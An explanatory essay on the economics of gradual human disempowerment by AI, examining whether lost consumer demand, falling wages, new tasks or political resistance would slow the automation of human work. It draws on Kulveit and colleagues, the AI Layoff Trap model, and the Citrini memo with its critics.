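# Would market feedbacks slow gradual human disempowerment?

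## Gradual disempowerment and what would slow it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their economies, governments and culture to artificial intelligence (AI) through a long series of ordinary decisions to let machines do what people used to do. This could happen without any machine seizing power, even if each decision seemed reasonable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the abrupt takeovers that dominated discussion of AI catastrophe. They presented a version of the argument that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a major AI research conference.

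Several forces might slow gradual disempowerment without anyone planning it. Customers who lose their wages stop buying, work that only people can do grows scarce and expensive, and voters get angry. If these forces grow along with the damage, they might slow the process or stop it at a tolerable point. If they are weak or counteract the wrong problem, disempowerment might still become complete.

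### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues ask why markets and governments give people roughly what they want, at least much of the time. This is partly because people exert explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions depend on human labour. A company needs staff, an army needs soldiers and a tax office needs clerks, so each has to keep many people healthy, trained and more or less willing. Staff also object, stall and quit. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and since no society has ever run without human labour, nobody has seen how institutions behave when they don't need it.

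AI weakens both implicit and explicit control. An employer that no longer needs staff doesn't have to consider what they will tolerate. Most people pay for their purchases with wages, so losing their jobs also reduces their explicit control as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more efficiently than human employees do. Losses in one area then spread to others. For example, a firm can use its money to influence the law, and favorable laws bring it more money. At the end of this process, people can neither command resources nor change outcomes.

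People who are gradually disempowered lose leverage, which is their ability to influence firms and states that need their work, spending, taxes, votes or consent. Taxes are on this list because people who pay none find it much harder to protect their interests, according to an article summarized in the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a news digest by the same writers.

Much of the US economy currently depends on ordinary people's spending and work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) and the labour share at about 60%. The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work rather than from owning capital such as buildings, machines and shares. Estimates of it vary with the method, but 60% is a fair round number. The spending figure is close to the 67.8%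 that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives for the first quarter of 2024 in *Shares of gross domestic product*.

Consumers can account for a large share of GDP without having much power over the economy, though. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual series, the consumption share peaked at 81.8% in 1932, during the worst of the Depression. Consumers were in a weak position, but other spending, especially investment, had fallen further. The share dropped from 62.7% in 1941 to below 54% in 1942, as the government converted factories to war production. So an economy can run at full capacity while households buy little more than half of its output, as long as someone else buys the rest.

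### Why firms would go along, and where it ends

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would replace people mainly because of competition, even if no firm wanted to. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about, say, stock, prices or investment, a company that insists on a human check at every step falls behind a rival that doesn't. AI is also easier to scale, because a company can run another instance of a system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. Kulveit and colleagues also expect regulators to move more slowly than the firms they regulate. Finally, they argue that if people expect AI to take over a profession, they stop training for it and employers stop paying for training, and the shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to use AI.

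Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live very comfortably, even better than now, while their share of the economy and their influence over its direction keep shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably secure what they need to live. This could happen, for example, if machine-run businesses outbid households for land and energy.

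The distinction matters because living standards can rise during the relative kind, so a person who watches only incomes would see nothing wrong. The 2026 paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) describes roughly this sort of economy and calls it the "Hollow Economy". In it, measured activity grows explosively, but humans gradually lose control of it because firms profit from deploying AI whose work nobody has properly checked.

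How bad relative disempowerment is depends a good deal on whether people could undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Temporary dependence on machines doesn't meet this standard, and neither does delegation that people can revoke. By this standard, a force that saved no jobs could still be valuable if it preserved people's means of regaining influence.

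Some critics doubt that everyone would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson expects the income from AI to flow to its human owners, which would concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. His objection is more about ownership and taxation than about what would slow disempowerment, and it offers little reassurance to the majority, who live mainly from their work.

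### How wages connect making and buying

The simplest candidate for a force that pushes back is the loss of customers, and a small example shows how it would operate. Suppose a town produces goods worth $100 a day. Workers receive $60 of this in wages and owners keep $40 in profit, so the labour share is 60%. Workers spend 90 cents of every dollar they receive and owners spend 40 cents. Economists call this fraction the marginal propensity to consume: the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. The shops therefore sell $54 worth of goods to workers and $16 worth to owners, $70 in all, and the other $30 of output consists of new buildings and machines. (These are imaginary numbers, chosen to land near the American proportions.)

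Now the owners install AI that does half the work. Ignoring the cost of the AI, wages fall to $30 and profits rise to $70. If workers and owners each spend the same share of their income as before, workers buy $27 worth of goods and owners buy $28 worth. Total sales are $55, which is $15 less than before.

What happens next depends on what the owners do with the extra $15. If they neither spend nor invest it, production has to shrink, and the town has a slump. If they put it into more machines, total production stays at $100, and the town avoids a slump but makes less bread and more computers. They could also start buying more expensive things for themselves. Prices might fall too, so that the remaining wages buy more. The size of the gap depends on how differently workers and owners spend, and economists who want to study the gap in isolation make that difference as large as possible. *The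 AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of competing firms that automate, assumes in its basic version that owners spend nothing on the affected industry's products.

The American economy of 2026 somewhat resembles the town that builds computers. The economist Dean Baker reported that consumption grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter and investment at 12.7%. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributed the rise in consumption to stock market gains and the rise in investment almost entirely to AI. If he is right, wealth can drive spending growth for a while, much more than wages do. That growth can also stop when share prices fall, as Baker also warns.

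### Tasks, old and new

The town example treats work as a single unit, but economists who study automation usually divide it into tasks. In a task model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. An accountant's office has to enter invoices, chase late payers, prepare accounts and calm upset clients. Software that reads invoices takes over entering them. The accountant still does the other tasks, possibly for more clients.

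Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known model of this kind. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), automation pushes people out of existing work, while the creation of new tasks in which people are better than machines brings them back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second effect reinstatement and regard it as the more powerful of the forces that offset automation. Cheaper production also raises the demand for labour, but even when that effect is strong, output per worker rises more than wages do, so the labour share falls.

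There is historical evidence for reinstatement. As machines took over textile work during Britain's Industrial Revolution, new jobs appeared in engineering, repair, clerical work and finance. In a short summary of their research, Acemoglu and Restrepo linked about 60% of the roughly 50 million US jobs added over 35 years to occupations with new job titles. That period ends around 2015, so the figure covers computers and industrial robots but is weak evidence about machines that can write a legal brief.

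In the model, market incentives, rather than luck, drive reinstatement. Automation raises output per worker more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what the economy produces. Firms then save less by automating another task, and inventors have more reason to develop products and services that use human labour. As a result, automation slows, new tasks arrive faster, and the labour share stabilises.

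In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the economy gradually returns to its old labour share if a burst of automation came about by chance. If automating has become permanently easier compared with inventing new work for people, the economy settles at a lower share. If capital is cheap enough in the long run relative to wages, automation continues until it covers every task. They call the self-correcting case plausible but don't guarantee it. Even that case has a downside, because the correction works by making people cheap to hire.

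The bigger worry is whether people would be better than machines at the new tasks. Economists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising in the work for which it gives up least, even if the other party is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit replies that the principle depends on the surgeon having limited hours, whereas the owner of a busy AI system can start another copy. The price of human work then can't exceed the cost of running that copy, which in Kulveit's illustration is one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Comparative advantage would still hold at that price, but people couldn't live on their wages.

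The essay also warns against treating a model's results as a forecast. Economists normally assume that only people consume, that the state protects property, and that capital and labour are distinct. AI systems that owned assets and spent money would undermine these assumptions and the town example, in which lost wages reduce sales because only people buy things. Kulveit roughly calculates that if a forecast relies on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they surely aren't, and a conclusion can survive the failure of an assumption it doesn't need. Still, a model in which automation slows itself down is much stronger evidence about that mechanism and its conditions than about what will happen.

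### Brakes and delays

Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls, while negative feedback dampens it, as when a thermostat turns the heating off as the room warms up. The philosopher Petr Jedlička complains that writers on gradual AI risk have modelled only positive feedback. In his reading of the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, economic losses lead to political losses, which lead to further economic losses, and society declines "without meaningful opposition" (Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*).

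The complaint fairly identifies a real gap, but not how large it is. Jedlička lists ways societies might resist, from strikes to riots, but does not estimate how strong that resistance would be. Jedlička also focuses mostly on conflict and politics, and says less about markets.

A brake is a force that arises from the displacement of people and slows further displacement. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, for example, automation makes labour cheaper, which makes further automation less attractive. *The AI Layoff Trap* also uses the word "brake" when it asks why firms that can all see their customers losing income do not hold back.

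A delay is something else. Hospitals buy software slowly. Old computer systems are hard to connect to new ones, and managers take years to reorganise a department around a new tool. All of this holds back AI, and none of it happens because people have lost their jobs. Tawil, in a 2026 review of the AI jobs debate for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts the participants into camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to take over a large portion of white-collar work within roughly a decade. The "patient", among whom Tawil counts the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to displace and complement workers gradually over several decades or more. (A third camp, the "excited", expects more new work than lost work.)

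If those who expect slow adoption are right, that is good news, since several decades are long enough to retrain people and rewrite laws. But slow adoption alone doesn't change the eventual outcome. A delay doesn't tend to get stronger as more people are displaced, and it ends when its cause does, for example when a hospital replaces its old computers. A brake that did get stronger could in principle hold the process at some level indefinitely.

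A delay and a brake can look identical from outside, at least at first. If patients refuse to see an AI doctor because they find it creepy, that is a delay, and it may fade as they get used to it. It is a brake if they refuse because they have watched their neighbours lose their jobs to AI.

### What to ask of a supposed brake

Three questions help assess how much protection a force would give, regardless of whether it appears in an economic model, the history of earlier machines or the news.

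*Does displacement trigger the brake and strengthen it?* Lost sales meet this test, because the more wages disappear, the fewer customers remain. A chip shortage fails it, because the shortage would exist even if nobody had lost a job. Political anger is harder to classify. Jedlička remarks that whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused it, so anger may run well ahead of displacement or lag far behind it. The spread of AI also gives some people a stake in its continuing, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, and Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" as a political bloc. More displacement could therefore strengthen both opposition to AI and support for it.

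A subtler problem with brakes that depend on people acting is that people may become less able to resist just as their wish to resist grows. Davidson argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that their incentive to stop it becomes enormous if everyone is losing out. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks what would prevent a politician from winning an election by promising to end an arrangement that leaves voters starving. These are good points about motive, but people also need the means to resist. A strike, for example, hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective somewhere in the middle of the process, and people who waited for matters to become unbearable might find that they had waited too long.

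Market feedbacks could slow the growth of output without slowing the replacement of people. In the imaginary town, the missing $15 of sales could cause a slump, and output would certainly grow more slowly. Yet a baker with fewer customers still has good reason to use a machine that costs less than an assistant, perhaps more than before, because money is tight. The slump would slow replacement only through some further effect, such as banks no longer lending for new machines or wages falling until people cost less than the AI. Similarly, a task that machines cannot do may be a bottleneck that holds back the whole economy's growth while employing very few people.

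*Would people keep their leverage, or only their income?* Governments could replace lost wages with regular payments to everyone, which would bring the shoppers back to the town. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution shifts the burden to the state. People who used to be paid because an employer needed them would be paid because a government chose to pay them, so the outcome would depend on what keeps that government responsive. Whether votes, taxes on AI or share ownership could do that is disputed. A miner who dislikes the terms can stop digging, and the mine loses money that day, whereas someone who lives on a public payment can spend it and vote but has no work to withhold.

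## Why firms keep automating as their customers lose income: the AI Layoff Trap model

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, examines whether firms would hold back from replacing workers because workers are also customers. The firms in its model foresee exactly how much spending their layoffs will destroy, but they still automate more than is good for them as a group, because most of the lost sales fall on their rivals. Economists call this harm to rivals a demand externality, and each firm ignores it when deciding how much to automate.

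### Where a firm stops

In a simple example, seven identical firms share the same customers equally. Each has 100 tasks and pays workers $1 per task. AI can do a task equally well for 30 cents, so automating it saves the firm 70 cents. The displaced worker makes up 30 cents of the lost dollar from a new job or benefits, and is 70 cents poorer. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so the sector loses 35 cents of sales. The firm that laid the worker off loses only 5 cents of that, and the other six lose 30 cents between them.

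In the example, the first tasks cost almost nothing to automate, but later ones are harder, and the cost rises by one cent for every 1% of tasks the firm has already automated. A firm therefore stops at 65%, where the next task would save it 70 cents but cost 65 cents to automate and 5 cents in its own lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 cents of sales lost among them and stop at 35%.

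Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write the wage for a task as w and the cost of using AI for it as c. The rest of the model needs four quantities:

- s = w − c is the cost saving per task.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the demand loss per task. Here η is the fraction of the lost wage that displaced workers recover, and λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend in the sector.
- k is the friction, which sets how fast the cost of handing over tasks rises.
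- N is the number of firms.

Let αᵢ be the share of its tasks that firm i automates, and ᾱ the average share across all firms. If each firm has L tasks and would earn Π₀ without any automation, its profit is

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²).

The terms in brackets are the savings, the lost sales and the cost of handing tasks over. When one firm automates a little more, the average ᾱ rises by only 1/N as much as αᵢ does. The extra profit per task is therefore s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ, and the firm stops when this reaches zero, at

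α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms move together, ᾱ rises as fast as αᵢ and the whole of ℓ counts. Their joint profit is highest at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

With w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, the saving is 0.7 and the demand loss 0.35, which gives the 65% and 35% above. (A result below 0 means no automation, and one above 1 means complete automation.)

At 35% automation, each firm earns about $6.10 more than it would without AI, compared with $1.60 more at 65%. Workers' income per firm, including what displaced workers recover, falls from $100 to $75.50 at 35% and to $54.50 at 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasise that over-automation harms owners as well as workers. Owners do earn less than in the coordinated outcome, but in this example they still earn slightly more than they would with no automation.

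In the same example, firms that ignored their customers would automate 70% of their tasks, so anticipating lost sales reduces automation by five percentage points. That reduction doesn't grow as displacement spreads. Rivals' automation lowers a firm's profit but doesn't change how much the firm automates, because automating less would not bring back the customers lost to rivals' automation.

*Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (Ganz 2026) interprets the result as an example of Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which firms can survive only by doing things that undermine the system they all depend on. That idea fits the model's outcome better than its mechanism. In the basic model, a firm that kept all its workers would have higher costs than its rivals but just as many customers, and it would choose to automate 65% of its tasks even if the other six firms automated none. Competition causes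 harm in this model by spreading the lost sales over many firms.

### More firms and better machines

A single firm serving the whole market would bear the full 35 cents itself and stop automating at 35%. Two firms would stop at 52.5%, and a hundred at almost 70%. The restraint on automation is strongest under monopoly, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries rather than among dominant technology companies.

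If the cost of AI falls from 30 cents to 10, the seven firms automate 85% of their tasks and the jointly best share rises to 55%. The gap remains 30 percentage points because cheaper AI is worth as much to the group as to a single firm. If AI instead becomes easier to install, with k falling from 1 to 0.35, both formulas give 100%, so no human work remains in the sector. The trap disappears because even a monopolist who bore every lost sale would automate every task.

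The model so far assumes that AI does each task only as well as a person. If AI does the task better, firms also compete for customers. A firm that produces more per task takes sales from its rivals until they do the same and the gains cancel out. Suppose outside customers spend $1,000 in the sector, on top of what its own workers spend, and AI produces 10% more per task than a person does. The seven firms then automate about 78% of their tasks, while the share that is best for them jointly stays at 35%. AI's advantage raises automation by 13 percentage points, more than twice as much as concern for customers reduces it.

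### The prisoner's dilemma

When automating a task costs nothing (k = 0), each automated task adds the same profit, s − ℓ/N, so a firm automates everything if this is positive and nothing if it isn't. Firms refrain from automating only if their number, N, is no more than ℓ/s.

Above that number, they face a prisoner's dilemma whenever an automated task saves less than the sector loses in sales. Take two firms, a saving of 40 cents per task and a demand loss of 60 cents, which the two share equally. Their profits per task change as follows:

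| | B keeps its workers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its workers** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −30¢, B: +10¢ |
| **A automates** | A: +10¢, B: −30¢ | A: −20¢, B: −20¢ |

A and B each earn 10 cents more by automating, whatever the other does. So both automate and end up 20 cents worse off than if neither had. Promising each other to hold back doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

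But this dilemma arises only if AI is fairly expensive. When AI costs almost nothing, replacing a worker saves nearly the whole wage, and the lost sales can't exceed the wage. Firms then gain as a group from replacing everyone, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider whether falling profits might drive firms out of the market until so few remain that they limit their own automation. They computed outcomes for many combinations of costs and spending habits, and in over 94% of the relevant cases, too many firms remained for this to happen. In one frictionless case, the prospect of setting off full automation keeps new competitors out, so workers keep their jobs and the existing firms keep their market power.

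### Which remedies change the decision

A policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes what the next task saves or costs them. Putting the seven-firm example into the formulas for each remedy gives these results:

| Remedy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
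| Retraining raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 67% | 50% |
| Four of the seven firms coordinate | 50% (the other three: 65%) | 35% |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays people the same amount whether or not they have a job. It increases every firm's sales, but laying off one more worker still costs the firm 5 cents. It could also make over-automation slightly worse by attracting new firms, since each firm would then bear a smaller part of the loss from a layoff. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable one after it.

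Worker equity helps a little. If workers own shares, lower profits reduce their spending too, so each firm bears more of the damage it does. But even giving workers all the profits lowers automation by only about four points. Firms wouldn't do this voluntarily, because a dollar of profit that a firm gives its workers brings back only 7 cents in sales.

Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, from 30 points to 17. It does so mainly by making automation less harmful, since displaced workers can spend more. Retraining helps the workers who find new jobs, but it doesn't slow automation, because that extra spending leads firms to automate slightly more.

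An agreement among firms works only to the extent that they join. Each member can gain by quietly automating more, and rivals can't easily see what it has done. By the time they find out, it may have made investments that nobody can reverse. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers misses most of the problem, since the loss falls largely on other firms. (Severance pay does reduce automation, because it eats into the saving.)

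The remedy that fully closes the gap is a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task. In the example, the tax is 30 cents, which equals the loss each automated task causes the other six firms. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they impose on others. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

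An automation tax would require the authorities to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. Firms would also have reason to fight the tax, even though it makes them act in their joint interest. Unless the government returned the revenue to them, each would be about $6 worse off than with no policy, before counting any extra sales from how the government used the revenue. Displaced workers also have a claim to that money.

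"Corrects" also has a narrow meaning here, because the tax is set to achieve the level of automation that maximises the firms' joint profit. If k were 0.35, firms would still replace all their workers even after paying the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also analyse a planner who values workers' income directly. In the example, a planner who gave that income one third of the weight and profits two thirds would ban automation in the sector. This calculation leaves out any benefit to consumers from cheaper goods. The tax is a remedy for waste, so people who want to preserve human leverage would need a higher tax or a different measure.

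### When displaced workers end up better paid

The argument depends on η being below 1. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs and η rises above 1, automation raises their income and increases demand. Each firm then receives only part of the extra sales it creates, so firms automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. With η = 1.2, for example, the seven firms would automate 71% of their tasks, although 80% would be jointly best.

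Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely in most economies for now, because workers who lost their jobs in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. This is good evidence about those workers but weaker evidence about total spending, since automation may also raise other people's pay, such as that of the electricians who wire data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention such jobs as a possible way for η to rise above 1.

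Public statements of the result include this condition, though it is easy to miss. Boston University's June 2026 press release, *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, describes what happens if layoffs outpace the economy's ability to reabsorb workers. The version of the abstract that Ganz quoted in August places the model in "a transitioning economy".

### Falling wages and spending owners

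The basic model holds wages fixed, so it leaves out the feedback from cheaper labour in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add this feedback in an extension, and it slows automation. If the wage in the example falls by 0.5% for every 1% of tasks that firms automate, automation settles at 44% of tasks instead of 65%, and wages end up 22% lower.

Falling wages slow automation much more than concern for customers does, but they also reduce workers' income. To stop automation completely, the wage would have to fall from $1 to about 32 cents, barely more than the AI costs. If AI cost 10 cents, the wage would have to fall below 11 cents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic resolution. Each firm also still bears only a seventh of the lost sales it causes, so firms over-automate to some extent as long as they automate at all.

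Another extension lets owners spend some of their profits in the sector. If they spend 40% there, the seven firms automate 62% of their tasks, only three percentage points less than if owners spent nothing there. Without friction, owners' spending can matter more. In the example, each automated task saves twice as much as it costs in sales, so owners replace all the lost sales once they spend half their profits in the sector. Where a task saves less than it costs in sales, as in the prisoner's dilemma, owners can't replace the lost sales even by spending all their profits there.

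### From one sector to a whole economy

*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a newsletter post, criticises the model for assuming a closed sector with identical firms and for treating AI's capabilities and costs as known. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas anticipate the objection about a closed sector, arguing that modelling a single sector understates the problem because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others.

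That is right, but the size of the effect depends on what the sector represents. People who work for accountancy firms buy very little accountancy. If workers spent only 1% of their income on their own industry's products, the seven firms would automate 69.9% of their tasks and the best share for them jointly would be 69.3%, so the trap would hardly matter. λ can be near one half only if the "sector" is something like the whole consumer economy, and then it is much harder to justify assuming that money disappears from it. Owners spend or invest what they save on wages, and the 30 cents per task that firms pay for AI becomes income for the people who supply chips, electricity and software. The basic model counts none of this as demand.

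The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that falling prices naturally slow a spiral of layoffs and lost spending, because people buy more when things get cheaper. Albrecht was criticising a different scenario, but the point partly applies here. In the model, income alone determines how much people spend in the sector, so lower prices let them buy more goods without increasing firms' revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare therefore understates what consumers gain from more productive AI. In reality, a sector that cut its prices might also attract spending from elsewhere.

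The model can't produce a collapse because it has only one period, so lost sales never lead to a second round of layoffs. In the seven-firm example with $1,000 of outside spending, sales fall by about 12%. Whether such a fall would grow into a general slump depends on banks, investment and the central bank, which the model leaves out.

Heavy displacement can also accompany rapid growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is linked to the AI company Anthropic. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, yet GDP grows by 15% a year while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. These are conditional scenarios, not forecasts, but they show that job losses on this scale do not by themselves imply falling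 output.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a way to detect the trap. Cheaper technology should normally raise profits, so falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be hard to explain without a demand externality. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, but accept that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to show. Even at that scale, the test would catch only severe cases, since profits in the seven-firm example still rise when firms automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

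## Whether automation could cause a slump that halts it: the Citrini memo of 2026

The *AI Layoff Trap* model stops after one round of layoffs. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which drew an enormous readership that February, is a fictional account of the later rounds. It is written as a memo from June 2028, in which a financial research firm explains how AI that exceeded every expectation wrecked the economy. Citrini and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, who had the idea, present it as a scenario, not a prediction. Most of their critics call it "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis".

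### The scenario and the share prices

In the memo, companies begin replacing office workers in early 2026. Profits rise, and the companies spend them on more AI. The people they lay off find worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 at a software company ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and so many others do the same that existing drivers' pay falls. The laid-off workers and the existing drivers buy less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut costs by replacing more people with AI. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has lost 38% of its value, and the labour share has fallen from 56% to 46%.

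Citrini calls this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". (Negative here means harmful. Strictly speaking, the feedback is positive.)

By Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending, so losing fairly few well-paid jobs removes a lot of that spending and makes the loop worse. A 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. These earners' mortgages, part of a $13 trillion market, also worsen the loop, because lenders start to doubt that the borrowers can repay. Meanwhile, the government collects less tax on wages just when more people need its help.

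The memo came out on a Sunday, and the social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday, 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7% and the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. It is hard to tell how much of this the memo caused. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) gives President Trump's decision to raise new tariffs from 10% to 15% as a second reason.

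Some individual shares fell much further. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) lists American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all mentioned in the memo, among the losers. IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000. But *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop* (Brady, 2026) notes that Anthropic had also just announced that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs on IBM computers.

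Even the falls in share prices that the memo did cause are weak evidence about consumer demand. An investor who thought AI agents could find cheaper ways to pay might sell shares in a card company without believing that the whole economy would shrink.

### Why most economists were unconvinced

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that if AI raises output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This follows from accounting, because someone buys everything an economy produces, if unsold stock counts as investment by the firm that holds it. The argument rules out "Ghost GDP", the memo's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, but not a recession, in which output and spending fall together. In the memo's scenario, output is shrinking by the middle of 2027.

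Citadel also lists what would have to happen for demand to stay depressed. Firms would have to adopt AI much faster and replace nearly all labour with it, governments would have to do nothing, and new investment would have to absorb hardly any of the profits. Computing capacity would also have to grow without limit. (Citadel expects the rising cost of compute to stop firms replacing people well before that.)

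Tyler Cowen answered more bluntly, with "No", in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* He relies on Say's law, the principle that producing things generates the income to buy them, which economists trace to Jean-Baptiste Say's 1803 treatise. If AI companies earn billions, Cowen reasons, they must be selling to somebody, so prices must be low enough for most people to buy a great deal. Falling prices also make people's savings worth more, and exciting new products encourage people to spend.

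The weak point here is debt. Falling prices make savings worth more, but they also make a mortgage harder to repay, and the office workers in the memo have large mortgages. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman accepts that AI could cause a recession if the firms and workers who lose from it were so deep in debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence that they are that deep in debt.

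Many people would still come out ahead. With unemployment at 10.2%, almost nine in ten workers would have jobs. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro imagines a married couple, both nurses, whose work is as much in demand as ever while AI makes much of what they buy cheaper, leaving them money to spend on other things. This seems right for nurses, at least until displaced workers such as product managers retrain and compete with them for jobs.

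Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that the Citrini memo has no explicit model, so nobody can check its assumptions about how the economy works. Smith thinks failing companies could set off a financial crisis, but that this is unlikely and that governments know how to deal with one.

These critics wanted to reassure people about the economy, and they mostly succeed. But if they are right, lost wages can't slow automation, because firms never run short of customers when owners' spending and investment fully replace workers' spending. Cowen says the argument holds whether or not anyone likes the resulting distribution of income.

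### Whether falling sales slow the machines

In Citrini's story, a slump speeds up automation. Citrini argues that companies with falling sales would still buy more AI because it replaces existing spending. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have dropped by $15 million, so its revenue could fall by the same amount without reducing its profit.

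A slump is more likely to stop companies from building data centres than to stop other companies from using AI. A company can rent an AI service by the month, but a data centre builder, like a factory buying a robot, needs the money up front, and banks may refuse to lend it in a recession.

It is less clear why a slump would make firms automate more, since a profitable firm should also want AI if it is cheaper than staff. Managers may put off unpleasant changes until they have to make them, and there is some evidence for this from earlier technology. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared American cities after the recession of 2007–2009. In the cities it hit hardest, employers raised the skill requirements in job advertisements more, and the increase went along with more investment in equipment. So recessions can hasten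 the replacement of routine work, although automation did not cause that recession.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen 2026) puts Citrini's loop into equations. In the model, AI directly reduces the labour share, disappointing sales make firms adopt AI faster and reduce it further, and new tasks for people raise it again. Depending on how fast AI improves and spreads and how quickly new tasks appear, the labour share holds up, settles at a lower level, or collapses to zero. But the model assumes that weak sales speed up adoption, which is the step that matters most here. The short proof of the threshold for collapse is also flawed, because in its stability formula a stronger direct effect of AI makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes.

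### How lost wages could halve output

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas had worked out the demand problem in a form that people can check. Imas starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each per day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so the island sells only the 200 items that the owners want, though its machines could produce 10,000.

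A larger example adds numbers. Households buy a certain amount whatever they earn, which Imas calls baseline consumption. They also spend part of their income: 90 cents of each dollar for workers and 20 cents for owners. If the labour share is s, the average fraction of income that people spend is

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s).

One person's spending becomes another's income, and that person spends part of it in turn. Adding up all the rounds gives

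output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average fraction spent).

Imas then supposes that AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average fraction spent | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52 |

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

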